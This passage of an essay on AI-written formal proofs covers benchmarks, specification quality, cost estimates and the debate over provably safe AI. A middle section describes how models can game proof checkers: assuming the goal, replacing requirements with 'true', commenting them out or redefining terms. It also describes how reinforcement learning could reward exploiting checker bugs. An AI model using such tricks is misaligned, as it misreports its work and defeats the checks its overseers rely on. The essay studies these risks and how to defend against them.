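The 82% and 27% that Tegmark quotes come from the last column, so no single model did that well. The rates cover only tasks that passed quality checks, and the Lean rates also leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. Dafny and Verus have an automatic solver that fills in many small steps. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it deals with fixed-size numbers, which can overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did badly in Lean because the Lean they had trained on was mostly mathematics, not code.

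Yao's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which Tegmark supervised, returned to 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen for the quality of their specifications. The nine models of 2025 had together solved about 31% of these. A newer model, GPT-5.4, solved 24.6% in five tries without reasoning before answering. When it could reason, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of mathematics, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty. How people use a model can therefore matter more than how new it is.

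Results also depend heavily on the tasks. *AlgoVeri*, published in February 2026, tests classical algorithms, including some on graphs and advanced data structures. GPT-5.3 Codex produced a fully correct solution for about 43% of the tasks in Dafny, but only about 12% in Verus and in Lean.

Models improved again over the summer. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 short Rust programs in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. This was easier than vericoding because the benchmark supplied the programs as well as the specifications.

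Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test. They had AI write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated the solutions into Lean and asked another AI to write statements about them. Their prover had half an hour for each of 2,000 statements and proved 1,054. Many of these proofs are difficult because they concern numbers as a computer stores them. For example, the average of a and b is (a + b) / 2, but in a program that uses 32-bit numbers, a + b may be too large to store, so the proof has to rule that out. Some of the 946 unproved statements may be false, because the AI that wrote them was told to include some false ones.

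### Larger programs

Most of these programs are short. Real software has many parts, and a proof about one part often uses facts about several others. Lwin tested AI agents on 100 proofs from 11 existing projects, which include work on compilers and programming languages. Even without his software, agents using leading models mostly solved 93 to 100 of them.

For these tasks, however, people had already chosen the definitions, divided each project into parts and proved many useful facts. *SeVerus* (2026) measures how much this help matters, using tasks from six Verus projects. For all three models tested, success fell and costs rose as the researchers removed more of the surrounding proof. A team starting a new verified system has none of this material, so results from finished projects probably make its job look too easy.

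AI agents wrote a complete program, the compression library lean-zip, and proved theorems about it, but no theorem covered the code that reads archive headers, which crashed when attacked. The agents could presumably have proved something about that code too, if anyone had written down what it should do.

### Proofs that change the question

An AI that has to produce an accepted proof can sometimes make the task easier by changing what it proves. Bursuc and colleagues had to block several such tricks. A model could tell the checker to assume what the model was meant to prove, or replace a requirement with the word "true", which any program satisfies. The researchers rejected proofs that contained such commands and did not let models edit the specification. They also expected models to open a comment before a requirement and close it afterwards, so that the checker would skip the requirement,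 but no model did.

An AI can also cheat more subtly, by keeping the theorem's wording but changing what a word in it means. For example, the theorem that 3 is the greatest number in the set {3, 5} is false, because "greatest" means that the number is in the set and nothing in the set is larger. If the AI first redefines "greatest" to mean only "in the set", Lean will accept the theorem. Lwin rejects new definitions that change the theorem's meaning. A second AI, which cannot see how the first one worked, also reviews each proof.

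Even when a model doesn't cheat, its proof can depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. In one of Lwin's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules, but 12 of the proofs relied on assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Such assumptions can come from unfinished proofs elsewhere in the same project.

None of these precautions helps if the checker itself has a bug. A second, independent checker is a sensible defence, and Lwin uses one, Nanoda, for some of his results. But both Lean and Nanoda accepted Ramana Kumar's bogus refutation of the Collatz conjecture.

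Training could make this problem worse. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using their tasks as rewards for reinforcement learning, because Lean can confirm each answer with little computation. A model that found a bug in the checker by chance would earn the same reward as for a real proof, and would learn to use the bug again. Once developers know about a bug, they can repair the checker and run every stored proof through it again, which will expose any that relied on the bug.

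### Who writes the specification

A perfect checker would still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so somebody still has to model the world and define "safe". Dickson doubts that AI will soon help much with either job.

Ammann expects AI to help with both, much as programming assistants already help people write code. A scientist could ask for a model of part of a power grid, and the assistant would draft it in a formal language. It could suggest changes to an existing model, or look for consequences that would probably surprise the scientist and so might reveal a mistake. It could search the literature for competing hypotheses to include. But Ammann does not want to automate the work completely, because that would expose people to the AI's errors and perhaps to deliberate deception. She wants experts to be able to read and check everything.

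People can accept a proof from an AI they distrust, as long as the proof checker works. Specifications require more caution because no program can check whether they capture what people wanted, since what people wanted is not written down in a form that a program can read.

Verina, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, tests how well AI models turn ordinary descriptions of 189 small programs into formal specifications. The best of the leading models tested in 2025 wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half of the tasks. It succeeded on fewer than 5% of the proofs at the first attempt. By October 2026, the prover that Ganguly and colleagues built could prove or disprove the statement in all 189 tasks. Current models are probably better at specifications too, but these tests do not measure by how much.

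Bursuc and colleagues used AI to translate many of their benchmark's specifications from one formal language to another, and an AI judge compared the translations with the originals. They then inspected a random sample of the programs that models had successfully proved. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Some of the weak specifications were already weak in the human-written originals. In roughly a quarter of the sampled successes, the model had proved something other than the intended property. *AlgoVeri* also reports a consistent gap between passing the verifier and being correct.

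At that rate, a project with 1,000 specifications would have about 240 faulty ones. Reviewers who caught nine out of ten would still miss 24. That may be acceptable in ordinary software, where people can fix problems as they appear, but Tegmark and Omohundro assume an adversary who will find any fault that matters.

AI provers can catch some errors in specifications. If a specification requires a sorting program to return a longer list than it received, the prover can show that no correct sorting program meets it, and the engineer will see that something is wrong. The prover gives no such warning when a specification is too weak, because a correct program can still be proved to satisfy it.

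People may also struggle to read specifications as fast as machines can produce them. Ganguly and colleagues generated 11,533 candidate specifications automatically. At ten minutes each, a careful reader would need more than 1,900 hours to review them, or about a year of full-time work. Teams could reduce the reading by reviewing only the specifications at the boundary of a system, such as the guarantees a database provides to its users. Lean would then check that the internal parts together meet those specifications, and nobody would have to approve each internal specification.

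A further problem with world models is that reading one is not enough to tell whether it is right. Ammann cites WorldCoder, a system in which a language model writes a program to predict how a simple simulated environment will behave. The AI can test its program against the simulation as many times as needed, but testing a model of how a new virus affects people would require laboratory work, which is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

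### How much cheaper can the whole job get?

AI that writes proofs can save only the time a project spends on proving. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 go into the proof and 20 into the specification, the world model and other work. If AI makes proving a hundred times faster, those 80 hours become 0.8, and the whole project takes 20.8 hours, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if proofs took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project could never become more than 5 times faster.

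| Share of the work spent on the proof | Saving if proofs become 100 times cheaper | Saving if proofs are free |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper |
| 80% | 4.8 times cheaper | 5 times cheaper |
| 50% | 2.0 times cheaper | 2 times cheaper |
| 10% | 1.1 times cheaper | 1.1 times cheaper |

The seL4 kernel is close to the first row, since its proof took about nine times as much work as its design and code. A proof that a DNA synthesis machine cannot harm anyone would probably be close to the last row, because most of the work would be biology. So the same progress in AI could transform the verification of operating systems and barely affect the cases that Dickson discusses.

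If Ammann is right, AI will reduce the remaining 20 hours too. Suppose people spend 15 of them writing the specification and world model and 5 checking them, and AI makes the writing ten times faster. The project then takes 7.3 hours (0.8 for the proof, 1.5 for writing and 5 for checking), almost 14 times less than before, and checking takes up more than two-thirds of that time. If the AI's drafts take twice as long to check because they need more care than a colleague's, the total is 12.3 hours, about 8 times less than before. These savings would still be large for a company that verifies software, but they are smaller than the drop in proof-writing time suggests, and they do not include replacing the old machines that run unverified software.

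### Whether the help comes in time

A plan that uses advanced AI to build safeguards has to succeed before that AI becomes dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that one part of their plan may not succeed in time. They think an AI may have to reach human level before it can turn its own knowledge into verifiable code, because humans are the only species that can do this fairly well. A second AI that studies the first one's network might avoid the problem, if the second AI could be less capable.

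Dickson extends the objection to modelling and specification in general. Experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing the models the plan requires. He argues that AGIs would at first be no better than human experts, so even a very large number of them might not be enough. He expects major help only from superintelligence, if at all.

Ammann answers that she is relying on abilities close to those models already have, such as writing code and solving mathematical problems. She does not think AI that can use formal methods implies a sudden leap to superintelligence.

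Events since 2024 support Ammann's view on software. AI can now write many useful proofs, and engineers can use it to draft specifications without waiting for superintelligence. Dickson still has a good case on biology, though his comparison with human experts is not the best reason for it. Many copies of an AI could read and calculate far faster than a human research community, but they would still have to wait six months for the result of a six-month experiment unless they found a faster one.

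The record of vericoding also doesn't remove the concern about an AI's own knowledge, because a model can excel at proving a sorting program correct and still be unable to express in code how it recognises a face or plans a complicated task.

AI models have gained abilities that help attackers along with those that help defenders. Yao recounts that Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from public release in 2026 after it showed it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An attacker with such a model needs only one flaw in one program, while a defender has to decide what each program should do, prove that it does so, and persuade people to install the new version. Delaying a model's release gives defenders some time, but AI speeds up the proof much more than the other two steps.

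Ammann hoped that people could use narrow AI systems for modelling, because these would be less dangerous than general ones. So far, general-purpose models like Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra have produced the best results in proving. That does not rule out narrow systems, but defenders may want help from the same models they are trying to contain. They can accept proofs from such a model if the checker is sound. To write the specification and the world model, they would be wiser to use people and a less capable AI that they have more reason to trust, even if the drafts are worse.
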